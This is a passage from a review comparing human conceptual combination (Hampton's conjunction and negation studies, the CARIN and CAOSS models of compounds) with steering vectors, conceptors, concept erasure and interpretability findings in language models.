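Whether the vectors strengthen or weaken each other's effects depends partly on the angles between them. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these angles for five conversational tones in a small Llama model. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If both vectors have length 1, adding "expert" to "concise" reduces the movement towards "concise" from 1 to 0.55. Adding "empathetic" to "casual" increases the movement towards "casual" from 1 to 1.46.

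Differences in length make this worse. In a separate set of vectors for personality traits, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If a vector of length 2.8 had a cosine similarity of −0.45 with one of length 1, adding both would move the activation 0.26 units against the shorter vector's direction. Giving every vector the same length prevents this reversal but doesn't change the cosine similarities.

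Ghasemi and colleagues had a language model score each output from 0 to 10 for each intended tone. Their main measure takes the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in these scores, and makes it negative unless every tone improved. This is a stricter "and" than people use, because a large gain in one tone can't make up for a failure to improve another. With plain addition of the tone vectors, the measure fell from 2.52 for one tone to 0.44 for two and −0.13 for three, though the average score for three tones still rose slightly, from 5.22 to 5.49. Their own method, which rotates activations within the subspace that the vectors span, did better on two tones but gained only 0.02 on three.

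Careful tuning doesn't solve the problem either. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried four ways of combining vectors for writing styles such as "formal" or "full of similes":

- removing the overlap between the vectors before adding them
- adding each vector at a different layer
- tuning the strength of each vector and averaging the results
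- giving all the vectors the same length and averaging them

With two vectors, every method lowered the average expression of the styles by at least 15 points out of 100, compared with steering for one style at a time. Expression fell further as the researchers added vectors, up to four. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text most coherent, but one of the two styles was often stronger than the other.

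The first method puts the vectors at right angles, at least when both act at the same layer, so it should have worked well if angles were the only problem. Part of the difficulty probably lies in later layers, which have to process a combination of changes that may never occur in ordinary text. Removing the overlap may also remove something that the second style needs.

Plain addition can work when the two targets have little to do with each other. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models to answer concisely in another language. The language and concision vectors were nearly at right angles, and the team added each at the layer where it had worked well alone. In Qwen2.5-14B, most languages scored high on a combined measure of language, brevity and relevance. One model, asked how vaccination works, answered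 in one short German sentence. But average scores were generally lower than when the models were simply asked for a brief answer in the language.

We learn little about overextension from this success. It is nearly always clear whether an answer is in German, so by Hampton and Jönsson's reasoning, people wouldn't overextend "a German answer which is concise" either. An answer can also be in German and concise without any conflict. Sports and games are harder because both categories are vague and their properties overlap.

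Researchers can extract a vector for a combination of two concepts directly and compare it with the vectors for the individual concepts. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of personality tendencies, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. They had three models play fictional characters and scored each character on eight tendencies. For each pair, they added the two scores and took the difference in average activations between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single-tendency vectors that was closest to the vector extracted for the pair.

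With the joint vector scaled to length 1, the part that the best weighted sum missed had an average length of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.19 in the three models, compared with 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38 for vectors from unrelated pairs. A missing part of 0.38 means the sum accounts for about 86% of the squared length (1 − 0.38²), so a weighted sum is a fairly good approximation. However, Zai and colleagues didn't test whether these sums steer the models as well as the joint vectors do. Their selection method also favours this result, because a character can reach a high total by scoring very high on one tendency and moderately on the other, which builds an averaging rule into the data. Selecting characters by the lower of their two scores would be a stricter test.

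Postmus and Abreu tested conceptor AND on GPT-J with three composite tasks, one of which combined finding opposites with translating from English into French. In all three, joining two conceptors this way gave more accurate answers than averaging two steering vectors. This is evidence that the method is useful, but not that it resembles human conjunction, because carrying out two tasks on one word isn't the same as belonging to two categories.

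Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, came closer to testing membership. They gave a small Gemma model 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of topics. Each question had one answer that fitted both topics, one for each topic alone, and a neutral one. They also measured how much the two topics' subspaces overlap, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). AND keeps only what two conceptors share, so it should work better when the overlap is larger.

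| Pair of topics | Overlap | Probability of "both", unsteered | Probability of "both", with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The increases are small and about the same size for both pairs, although the researchers expected AND to work poorly for the first. For that pair, the model gave the "both" answer a higher probability but didn't choose it more often. Because the researchers tested only two pairs and chose the best settings for each method, we can't conclude much from these results about how overlap affects AND.

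The design also can't detect overextension. The four answers are mutually exclusive, so the total probability of an answer that includes politics is the probability of "both" plus that of "politics only", which can't be lower than the probability of "both" alone. To find overextension, researchers have to ask about each category and the conjunction in separate questions, as Hampton did.

### Testing a steered model for overextension

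None of these steering experiments compares a model's judgments of a conjunction with its judgments of the parts. A researcher could make this comparison with a made-up word, by telling a model that a "blick" is a kind of activity and asking whether chess is a blick. In separate runs, the researcher would change the activation at "blick" by adding a sport vector, adding a game vector, adding the sum or average of the two, or applying conceptor AND. The model overextends if it accepts chess as a blick in a run that combines the two concepts but rejects it when steered with the sport vector alone.

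The researcher would have to set the strengths beforehand, using only the single categories, and then keep them fixed. Otherwise a stronger combined intervention could produce more yes answers for every item. The researcher could choose the strengths that make the model's answers about blicks match its answers about sports or games as closely as possible. The experiment would also need random vectors of the same length, in case any disturbance makes the model more likely to say yes. It would also need to count the opposite error, where the model rejects an item that it had accepted in both categories.

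To match people's behaviour, the model would have to overextend the same items they do. Hampton's original ratings wouldn't be enough to test this, because each average came from ten people and the findings may be in the model's training data. New pairs of categories, with perhaps a hundred raters per item, would give a better comparison. If strengths along an axis behave like degrees of membership, conceptor AND should be too strict, averaging should accept too many clear non-members, and neither should fit as well as a geometric mean. The later layers could change this, so the experiment is worth running.

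To show a mechanistic match, researchers would have to study the model as it reads "sports which are games", without altering its activations. They could check whether the activation at "games" contains roughly the average of the two concept vectors. They could then replace the sport component with the hobby component from "hobbies which are games" and see whether the model's judgments of chess change accordingly.

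Testing both word orders would help show how a model combines two concepts. A sum of two vectors is the same in either order, and so is conceptor AND, but people give more weight to the category in the relative clause. A language model that reads from left to right also treats the two words differently. In "sports which are games", the activation at "games" can contain information about "sports", but not the other way round. If the model's judgments shift with word order as people's do, neither a sum with fixed strengths nor conceptor AND can fully explain what it computes.

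## Tools which are not weapons: negating and removing a concept

In logic, "tools which are not weapons" means all the tools except those that are weapons. Interpretability researchers also remove concepts from activations, and some call the operation NOT. But people who hear "a tool which is not a weapon" keep most of what they know about tools, and often think of particular tools that fit.

### How people understand "not a weapon"

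In 1997, Hampton extended his work on "and" with two experiments on "not". He tested "not" within phrases such as "tools which are not weapons", because "not weapons" on its own also covers things like clouds and prime numbers, and nobody can sensibly say what is typical of such a category. In the first experiment, 120 Stanford students rated 20 items for each of six pairs of categories, using the same −3 to +3 scale as before. One group of 20 rated the items as tools, another as weapons, and others as "tools which are weapons", "tools which are not weapons", "weapons which are tools" or "weapons which are not tools". No student rated the same item under two headings, so question order can't explain the results.

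Under the logical rule, the share of people who call something a tool which is not a weapon should not exceed either the share who call it a tool or the share who deny that it is a weapon, but it often did. Leaving out borderline ratings, all the students called a screwdriver a tool and only 15% denied that it was a weapon, yet 60% called it a tool which is not a weapon. On average, the share exceeded the logical limit by 14 percentage points, compared with about 10 for phrases without "not". For a few items, it exceeded both shares. For example, 70% called a hi-fi a household appliance and 30% denied that it was furniture, but 88% called it a household appliance which is not furniture.

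Despite these errors, the average ratings were very regular. An item's ratings for the two categories accounted for about 93% of the variation in its rating for the negated phrase, and the negated category always had a negative weight. Apart from a constant, the best equation for "tools which are not weapons" was

0.18 × (rating as a tool) − 0.76 × (rating as a weapon).

For "weapons which are not tools", it was

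0.78 × (rating as a weapon) − 0.39 × (rating as a tool) − 0.20 × (the product of the two).

Ten of the twelve equations had a product term like this one, which means that being a good weapon raises the rating less if the item is also a good tool. Each extra point as a weapon adds 1.38 to the rating if the item clearly isn't a tool (−3), but only 0.18 if it clearly is one (+3).

In the second experiment, 20 students in London listed properties of the negated phrases, and 40 others estimated what percentage of each category's members had each property. When students listed a property in a positive form, such as "has wheels", its estimated frequency in "A which are not B" depended almost entirely on A, with an average weight of 0.83 for A and −0.01 for B. Properties that students listed in a negative form, such as "does not use fuel" for vehicles which are not machines, were mostly common in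 the negated category. Negation could also change the estimates a lot. Students thought that all dwellings have a door, but that only 26% of dwellings which are not buildings have one.

So "not" negates some properties and leaves others unchanged. Hampton points out that "someone who is not a bachelor" probably refers to a married man, not a baby girl, because people apply "not" to marital status and still assume an adult male. The alternatives that remain, such as married or widowed, are called a contrast set. People also think of particular members of the new category. Of 76 positive properties that were rare in both original categories, 45 named or described an example, such as "is a burrow" for dwellings which are not buildings.

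Hampton suggests one way to include this in the selective modification model of "red apple". For "an apple which is not red", people would reduce the votes for red to zero and give colour more weight. With the earlier numbers for red, green and brown, the colour votes change from (25, 5, 0) to (0, 5, 0). Green apples become good examples because green is a common colour for apples, while blue apples gain nothing.

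### Four ways to take weapons out of a vector

Suppose a vector has three entries that measure how much something is used to make things, how easy it is to hold, and how dangerous it is. Let a = (5, 4, 2) stand for "tool" and b = (0, 3, 4) for "weapon". The vector b has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is u = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

**Subtraction** computes a − αb, where the researcher chooses the strength α.

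**Orthogonal negation** removes exactly the part of a vector a that points along another vector b. Its formula is a − (a·u)u, where u is the unit vector along b, which is the same formula used to project a feature out of an activation. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied it to search, where someone looking for suits to wear could use it to avoid results about lawsuits. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) uses a version of the same projection to model "not" in sentences.

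**Linear concept erasure** starts from labelled examples instead of a vector for the word. It aims to stop a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, from telling which examples have the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it is enough to make the averages of the two groups equal. If the averages differ along a unit direction d, and m is the average of all the examples, the simplest way is

a − ((a − m)·d)d,

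which gives every example the same value along d. Suppose the researcher uses tools that double as weapons and an equal number of tools that don't, and that the two groups differ only in their average danger, 5 and 1. Erasure then sets the danger of every tool to 3.

**Conceptor NOT** replaces a conceptor C with I − C. If the conceptor for weapons multiplies the three properties by 0, 0.5 and 0.9, its NOT multiplies them by 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

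| Operation on "tool" | Makes things | Easy to hold | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtraction, α = 1 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | 5 | −2 | −6 |
| Orthogonal negation | 5 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Linear erasure | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Conceptor NOT | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |

Orthogonal negation gives the same result as subtraction with α = 0.8. A larger α moves the tool past the neutral point, towards the opposite of a weapon. Subtraction, orthogonal negation and conceptor NOT all make the tool harder to hold, because weapons are easy to hold. People don't remove shared properties this way. Hampton's students assumed that birds which are not pets need to eat, even though pets need to eat too.

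Erasure keeps the tool easy to hold because both groups of examples share that property. But it also makes the tool more dangerous, because erasure is meant to make weapons and other tools indistinguishable, not to turn anything into a non-weapon. An operation closer to human negation would use the same direction d but set danger to 1, the average for tools that aren't weapons, giving (5, 4, 1). For "an apple which is not red", orthogonal negation matches Hampton's proposal exactly, because red has its own coordinate, where zero means that red is absent. Giving colour extra weight is still a separate step.

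Hampton's ratings allow a further test. If an item x gets a score from its dot product with the combined vector, subtraction gives

(a − αb)·x = a·x − α(b·x),

which has the negative weight that Hampton found. In his equations, the ratio of the negated category's weight to the other weight was about 4.2 for "tools which are not weapons" and 0.5 for "weapons which are not tools". Subtraction allows any ratio, but doesn't predict it. Orthogonal negation fixes α at a·b/‖b‖² for one order and a·b/‖a‖² for the other. These two numbers multiply to the square of the cosine similarity, which can't be greater than 1, whereas Hampton's ratios multiply to about 2.1. The product is above 1 for four of his six pairs, although only just for two of them, and each equation rests on 20 items. Neither formula has a product term, so they match people's ratings only roughly.

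Conceptor NOT can still help separate related topics. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combined it with AND in their four-answer test. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. But they build each conceptor from both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment, so applying NOT to a sentiment conceptor removes sentiment in general and can't turn a positive text into a negative one.

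### "Not hot" and "cold"

On a temperature scale where hot is 3 and cold is −3, projecting out temperature moves both to 0, which removes all information about temperature. "Not hot" rules out only part of the scale, leaving warm, cool and cold as possibilities, and no single point can represent that range.

Subtracting 6 turns hot into cold, which makes it look like antonymy. But it also turns cold into −9. The earlier argument against a fixed vector for "opposite" applies here too, because taking the opposite twice has to return to the start. A reflection,

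h − 2(h·u)u,

has this property, since it turns 3 into −3 and back again. Reflection is therefore the closest formal match for antonymy when the two opposites lie at equal distances from zero. Projection is a better match for negation in that it doesn't pick the opposite, but it removes too much. When the contrast set has only two members, such as alive and dead, "not" also picks the opposite, and the difference between negation and antonymy disappears.

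### How language models process "not"

None of these formulas shows what a language model does when it reads the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two possibilities with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model could promote words for animals and suppress those for amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal".

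Six open models preferred the right answer on only 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the prompts without "not". Adding "not" still moved the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Late attention heads contributed to the errors by promoting associated words such as "frog" regardless of the negation. When the researchers stopped the later attention layers from bringing in information from other words, the best accuracy for each model rose to 64–69%.

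The researchers examined the successful part of the process in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Middle layers then pass a combined representation to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation promotes words related to solids and liquids. They found evidence of this in more than 80% of their examples. The same attention layers also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly. This is closer to choosing from a contrast set than to projecting a concept out, because projection can remove "gas" but can't supply "liquid".

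Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that newer models have trouble with negation too. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases. When it changed its answer, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city.

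In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers compared activations at the end of the prompt with and without negation, using cases where the negation worked. In one middle layer, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean, even though the questions had different answers. Subtracting that mean a few layers later restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases, so adding a nearly constant vector seems to be one step in the model's own processing. The vector makes some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, and neurons in later layers promote an alternative. In this respect it resembles a function vector rather than a direction from one answer to another, such as from Madrid to Paris.

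Yoon and colleagues contrast this with human negation. They cite studies suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues cite others suggesting that people build a representation of the negated phrase. Both accounts could be right about different stages of the process. Neither team gave its prompts to people, so the contrast with human negation compares results from different tasks. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also a strange question because almost anything is a correct answer. Hampton avoided "not weapons" for the same reason.

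### Six ways to change a sentence

Negating a verb and replacing it with an antonym can have the same effect on an argument. If an engineer completed a project, both "The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project" must be false. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, asked whether models represent the difference between the two changes or only the resulting contradiction.

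The researchers used natural-language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested six operations, with 300 pairs of examples for each: negating a sentence, replacing a word with its antonym, changing a quantifier ("some" to "no"), making a term more general, making it more specific, and replacing it with another member of the same category ("engineers" to "designers"). They recorded how each change affected the activations of four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and found the four main directions of variation for each operation.

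A classifier identified the operation from these changes with 84.8–99.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers also measured selectivity, which is how strongly an operation's own changes project onto its directions, divided by how strongly other operations' changes do. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the best layers, selectivity ranged from 1.16 to 2.07, so the operations overlapped a lot. Negation averaged 1.03, and both negation and antonymy fell below 1 in several cases.

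The high classification accuracy may exaggerate how well the models separate these two operations. When the classifier had to choose only among the three operations that produce contradictions, its accuracy averaged 53.9% and reached 68.7% at best, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But even the lowest accuracy on all six operations, 84.8%, implies at least 70% on those three. The two analyses must therefore have used the activations differently, perhaps because the six-operation figures come from the best layer in each case. Negation also adds a word such as "not", which a classifier could detect without representing its meaning.

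To test for a causal effect, the researchers added each operation's average change to the activations for unaltered sentences to induce the operation. They subtracted it from the activations for altered sentences to reverse the operation. This worked to some extent in three of the four models but had almost no effect in Gemma 3 4B, although that model had the highest selectivity. The table shows how often the predicted label changed as intended, at the best layer and strength.

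| Model | Inducing negation | Reversing negation | Inducing antonymy | Reversing antonymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 96% | 28% | 78% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56% | 30% | 20% | 48% |

If the rest of the network responded the same way to adding and subtracting a vector, both should work about equally well. In Qwen2.5 3B, adding the negation vector almost never produced a contradiction, but subtracting it nearly always removed one. This may be partly because a model that generally tends to answer "follows" is easier to push towards that label. In Qwen3 1.7B, the main direction of variation reversed negation more often than the average change did (62% against 30%), but induced it less often (6% against 56%). The best vector for inducing an operation may therefore be a poor one for undoing it.

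The test also can't distinguish negation from antonymy, since both should change the label to "contradiction". A model that changes its answer after steering may represent the second sentence as "did not complete", as "abandoned", or as false. Interference between operations was mostly weak. Negation interfered with the others least, while antonymy was the target in two of the five strongest cases. In one of them, the direction for replacing a word with another member of its category raised the success rate by only about 8 percentage points over a random direction.

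As a further check, Aljaafari and colleagues used projection to remove the directions associated with the labels, which accounted for 88% of the variance in the activation changes. Average selectivity then rose from 1.19 to 2.84. Removing information about the answer can therefore leave information about the operation in place, and even make it stand out. But the researchers don't report whether a classifier could still recover the label, so we can't tell if the erasure was complete.

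Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the paper's main example, a company hired three new engineers. The paper labels "The company hired new staff" as neutral, although this follows from the first sentence, and "The company fired new engineers" as a contradiction, although a company can do both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote and checked the examples, and the researchers describe only one later check, of the file format. Negation is less open to this problem, because "did not hire new engineers" does contradict the first sentence.

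### Fake guns and counterfeit money

Some adjectives negate a noun without the word "not". A fake gun is usually not a gun, so linguists call "fake" a privative adjective. "Red" is not privative, because a red apple is an apple. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) used people's answers about whether the noun still applies in 798 adjective-noun pairs. The raters never accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but a fake watch typically counts as a watch. Many people doubted that a homemade cat is a cat, so even "homemade" can be privative.

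The answer can also depend on the situation. A fake crowd may still be a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but probably not if it is made up of painted dummies. When a short story made the situation clear, the best models in the study, including Llama 3 70B, answered about as accurately as people. For questions without a story, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible answers with how often people chose each one. Llama 3 70B came reasonably close on 75% of the pairs. It did about as well on pairs that never appeared in a large sample of web text, so memorised phrases probably don't explain its success. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

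In *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, Ross (2025) argues that privative meanings don't belong to one class of adjectives. A stone lion isn't a living lion, but "stone" has no such effect on "wall". Ross concludes that a theory of combination has to resolve contradictions between the adjective and the noun. Analogy with familiar phrases doesn't explain all the judgments.

Projecting "gun" out of "fake gun" would remove too much, because a fake gun has to look like a gun. A better operation would keep the appearance and change the ability to fire. The property to change depends on the noun. A counterfeit bill isn't legal money, whereas a fake watch can still tell the time and may lack only the right manufacturer. Removing the same direction from every noun couldn't make all these changes.

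A fixed "genuine" direction might capture what the uses of "fake" have in common. Projecting it out would leave open whether a gun is real, so "fake" would have to set it to a low value instead. The model would then need another step to decide whether something that isn't genuine still belongs to the category. That step has to produce different results for dollar bills and watches, and for the two kinds of fake crowd. To look for this step, researchers could move the adjective's contribution from "fake watch" to "watch" and from "fake gun" to "gun", and check whether the model still treats the watch as a watch but no longer treats the gun as a gun.

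## House dog and dog house: relations and roles

A dog house is a house and a house dog is a dog, but adding the vectors for "dog" and "house" gives the same result for both. Suppose the first entry of a vector measures how much something is an animal, and the second how much it is a dwelling. If dog is at (4, 0) and house is at (0, 4), the sum is (4, 4) in either order, which fits neither phrase. Giving the modifier (the first word) less weight than the head (the second) solves part of the problem. With weights of 0.25 and 1, dog house is at (1, 4) and house dog is at (4, 1).

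Even a weighted sum leaves out how the two things are related. A dog house is for a dog, a brick house is made of brick, and a country house is in the country. None of these phrases includes a word for the relation, so people have to infer it, and psychologists disagree about how they do so.

### Choosing a relation from a list

Gagné and Shoben (1997), in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations*, proposed that people choose from about 16 general relations, such as MADE OF, LOCATED, FOR and ABOUT. In their model, CARIN ("competition among relations in nominals"), the relations compete, and people settle on one faster if the modifier has often appeared with it before. "Mountain goat" should therefore be easier to understand than "mountain range", because "mountain" usually indicates where something is and rarely what it is made of.

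To measure these frequencies, Gagné and Shoben paired 91 modifiers with 91 heads. Of the 8,281 resulting phrases, 3,239 made sense, and they assigned a relation to each of those. "Mountain" used LOCATED 82% of the time and MADE OF 1% of the time. They then had people decide as quickly as possible whether phrases made sense, with 19 phrases of each of three kinds:

- The relation was common for both words, as in "plastic toy".
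- It was common for the modifier but not the head, as in "plastic equipment".
- It was common for the head but not the modifier, as in "plastic crisis" (a crisis about plastic).

People were slower on the third kind, but the first two didn't differ reliably. So response time seemed to depend on the modifier's past use but not the head's. Across the phrases, the modifier's frequency correlated with response time at −0.34, accounting for about 12% of the variation.

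Maguire, Devereux and colleagues (2007), in *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination*, doubted the frequencies because pairing every modifier with the same 91 heads produces many phrases that nobody uses. They classified 3,501 phrases from a large sample of British English, where LOCATED accounted for only 51% of the "mountain" phrases. By their figures, about half of the phrases in the experiment were in the wrong group. However, these more realistic frequencies predicted response times no better than the old ones (correlation −0.33). They suspect that word meanings determine both how often a relation occurs and how easy it is to understand. With only 57 phrases, though, neither correlation is precise enough to rule out an effect of experience.

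The list of relations was a problem too. "Family activities" could be activities that a family has, activities within a family, or activities for families. Flu pills and fertility pills are both FOR something, but one fights the flu and the other promotes fertility. The two researchers who classified the phrases agreed only 68% of the time on a sample of them.

CARIN's formula also fails to capture competition. Its first version is

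strength = P / (P + P₁ + P₂ + P₃),

where P is how often the modifier uses the right relation, and the other terms are the frequencies of its three most common rivals. If P is 0.5 and there is one rival, also at 0.5, the strength is 0.5. If three rivals share the other 0.5 equally, the strength is still 0.5, although none of them comes close to the right relation.

A later experiment tested whether the head really has no influence. Maguire, Maguire and Cater (2010), in *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds*, gave 24 students phrases such as these, with 20 of each kind:

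| Relation | Example | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for the modifier | plastic clock | 1,436 ms | 79% |
| Unusual, and the head rules out the usual one | plastic texture | 1,365 ms | 90% |
| Unusual, but the head allows the usual one | plastic dye | 1,568 ms | 65% |

CARIN predicts that the first kind will be fastest and that the other two will be equally slow. Instead, "plastic texture" was about 200 milliseconds faster than "plastic dye". Since a dye could be made of plastic but a texture can't, the usual relation can mislead people only about the dye. Gagné had already suggested that people use the head to check the relations the modifier brings to mind, as when they reject a planet located in the mountains. But if people tried LOCATED or MADE OF first every time, "plastic texture" should still have been slower than "plastic clock". It seems more likely that they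 respond to the pair of categories. In a related study of ordinary language, phrases that paired an area with an animal, such as "desert rodent", used LOCATED 91% of the time.

### Carrying over a property

Some phrases seem to involve no relation between two things. A "robin snake" could be a snake with a red breast, with no robin involved. Edward Wisniewski's dual-process theory therefore includes two ways of interpreting a phrase. In relation linking, the modifier fills a slot in the description of the head, as "mountain" in "mountain bird" fills the slot for where the bird lives. In property mapping, people compare the two concepts and transfer a property, such as the red breast, from the modifier to the head. The theory also allows hybrids, such as a cross between a robin and a hawk.

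Zachary Estes and Sam Glucksberg proposed a different account of how people pick the property. "Feather luggage" means light luggage because lightness is a prominent property of feathers and weight matters for luggage. "Feather storage" doesn't mean light storage, since storage has no relevant weight. In *Similarity, alignment, and conceptual combination*, Wisniewski (2000) replied by defending the view that people first align the two concepts. On both accounts, the property people pick depends on the two words together.

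In an experiment in Ciapparelli's thesis, *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, 160 participants chose which of two pictures better fitted an invented phrase, such as "walnut bread". When one picture showed a transferred property (bread shaped like a walnut) and the other showed both things (bread with pieces of walnut), more participants chose the property for 47 of the 80 phrases and the relation for 31, with two ties. Ciapparelli designed the phrases to cover the whole range between the two readings, so these numbers don't measure how common each reading is in ordinary language. They do show that both readings come easily to people, and that the preference varies smoothly from phrase to phrase.

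Property mapping closely matches an activation operation, the partial swap. If u is the direction for redness, the robin snake is

snake + (robin·u − snake·u)u,

which gives the snake the robin's redness and leaves everything else alone. The hard part is choosing u. A researcher supplies it, whereas people have to find a property that is both prominent in the modifier and relevant to the head. Relation linking can't work this way, because the mountain in "mountain bird" has to remain a separate thing from the bird.

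### The CAOSS model

Psychologists have also tried to learn the combining rule from data. Marelli, Gagné and Spalding (2017), in *Compounding as Abstract Operation in Semantic Space*, introduced the CAOSS model, which computes the vector for a compound as

c = Mu + Hv.

Here u is the vector for the modifier, v is the vector for the head, and M and H are matrices that stay the same for every compound. Researchers find M and H by regression, using compounds common enough to have their own word vectors. M captures how a word typically changes when it becomes a modifier, and H does the same for heads.

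Suppose that H leaves the head unchanged, and that M is

| Output | Animal in | Dwelling in |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dwelling | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With dog at (4, 0) and house at (0, 4), Mu for "dog" is (1, 2), so "dog house" is (1, 2) + (0, 4) = (1, 6). Mu for "house" is (0, 1), so "house dog" is (0, 1) + (4, 0) = (4, 1). The two phrases now differ, and not just because of the weights. The 0.5 in the matrix represents a pattern that training could have found, namely that animal modifiers often go with dwellings, as in "birdhouse" and "rabbit hutch".

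The model isn't given the relation that each compound uses, but it reproduces two effects of relations on people's response times. One is relational priming, in which "snowman" is easier to process after "snowball" because both use the relation MADE OF. The other is relational dominance, in which people respond more slowly when the relation is unusual for the modifier. Marelli and colleagues also found that the model's predictions differed between modifiers and heads in ways that fitted earlier experiments. But evidence on that difference has since become less clear. *Semantic Relation Priming Is Not Constituent-Specific*, which used electrical recordings from the scalp, concludes that priming doesn't depend on whether the modifier or the head is repeated.

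The formula has a limitation that these successes hide. "Plastic" contributes the same vector, M × plastic, to "plastic clock" and to "plastic texture". As a result,

plastic clock − paper clock = plastic texture − paper texture,

so the four compounds always form a parallelogram. The similarities that researchers compute from the vectors can still depend on the head, which may be why the model predicts response times well. But the vector itself has no room for the interaction that Maguire, Maguire and Cater found.

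One alternative gives each modifier its own matrix and multiplies the head word's vector by it. In an example from Ciapparelli, the matrix for "black" leaves coal at (0, 3) but moves eye from (3, 3) to (3, 0), because "black eye" means more than an eye that is black. But with 300-entry vectors, each modifier's matrix has 90,000 entries, and rare words don't appear in enough phrases to determine them.

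Ciapparelli's picture experiment also tested CAOSS on invented phrases. He translated its vectors into predictions of what each thing should look like. When the two pictures showed different readings of the phrase, people chose the predicted one 52.5% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. The predictions were no better than guessing when both pictures showed the same reading. Some of the error may come from the translation into images. *Compositionality in the semantic network* compares models of this kind with brain recordings, which a later section covers.

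### How language models interpret compounds

Language models can explain compounds in words, which makes them easier to compare with people. *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 38 phrases from an earlier experiment with people. Those people tended to interpret a stew skillet by its use, because skillets are man-made, and a swamp squash by what kind of squash it is, because squashes are natural. The proportions of each type of interpretation from GPT-3 correlated with people's at up to 0.93.

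The researchers then defined two nonsense words, such as one for a yellow tropical fruit and one for a piece of furniture, and asked GPT-3 what the compound meant. The correlation fell to 0.105. Even at the best setting, they had to reject about a third of the definitions. Across the experiment, about 30% of the rejected definitions reversed the head and the modifier. With ordinary words, GPT-3 could have relied on knowing how tables and fruit usually relate. Nonsense words removed that help, but the random strings of letters also made the prompt unusually hard to process.

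Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025), in *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, studied activations instead of answers. They replaced a compound such as "snowman" with a paraphrase such as "man made of snow" and measured how much the models' vectors changed. In both BERT-base and Llama-2-13b, the vectors changed less for paraphrases that people found more plausible, as we would expect if the vector for "snowman" already contained the relation MADE OF. The effect was much weaker for new compounds, and simpler models built from fixed word vectors did better on these. BERT and Llama may therefore have learned the meanings of familiar compounds as wholes instead of combining the words each time.

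*Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* also reports that models have serious trouble with new compounds and do better on concrete ones. But BERT dates from 2018, GPT-3 from 2020 and Llama 2 from 2023, so such failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

*Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick et al., 2025) tried to predict the relation from activations in four models. For Llama 3.2 and the small model Phi-1, predictions were about as good when the model had processed the two words separately as when it had processed the compound. For GPT-2 and DeepSeek-R1, processing the words together affected the predictions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models actively work out the relation. The result for Llama 3.2 and Phi-1 fits CARIN, since a model could store the usual relations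 of "mountain" with the word. It also means that finding the relation in a compound's activation isn't enough to show that the model combined the two words' meanings.

CAOSS has the same form as some operations on activations. If the head is fixed, Hv is constant, so Mu + Hv multiplies u by a matrix and adds a constant, as most steering methods do. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* found that ridge regression explains compound vectors well in recent embedding models, and a regression from the two words' vectors to the compound's has the same form as CAOSS. CAOSS also matches people's response times to familiar compounds well, but its match to behaviour is much less certain for new ones.

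A mechanistic match is plausible because of how transformers work. When a model reads "dog house", an attention head can take the activation u at "dog", multiply it by a matrix W, and add the result to the activation v at "house":

v + aWu.

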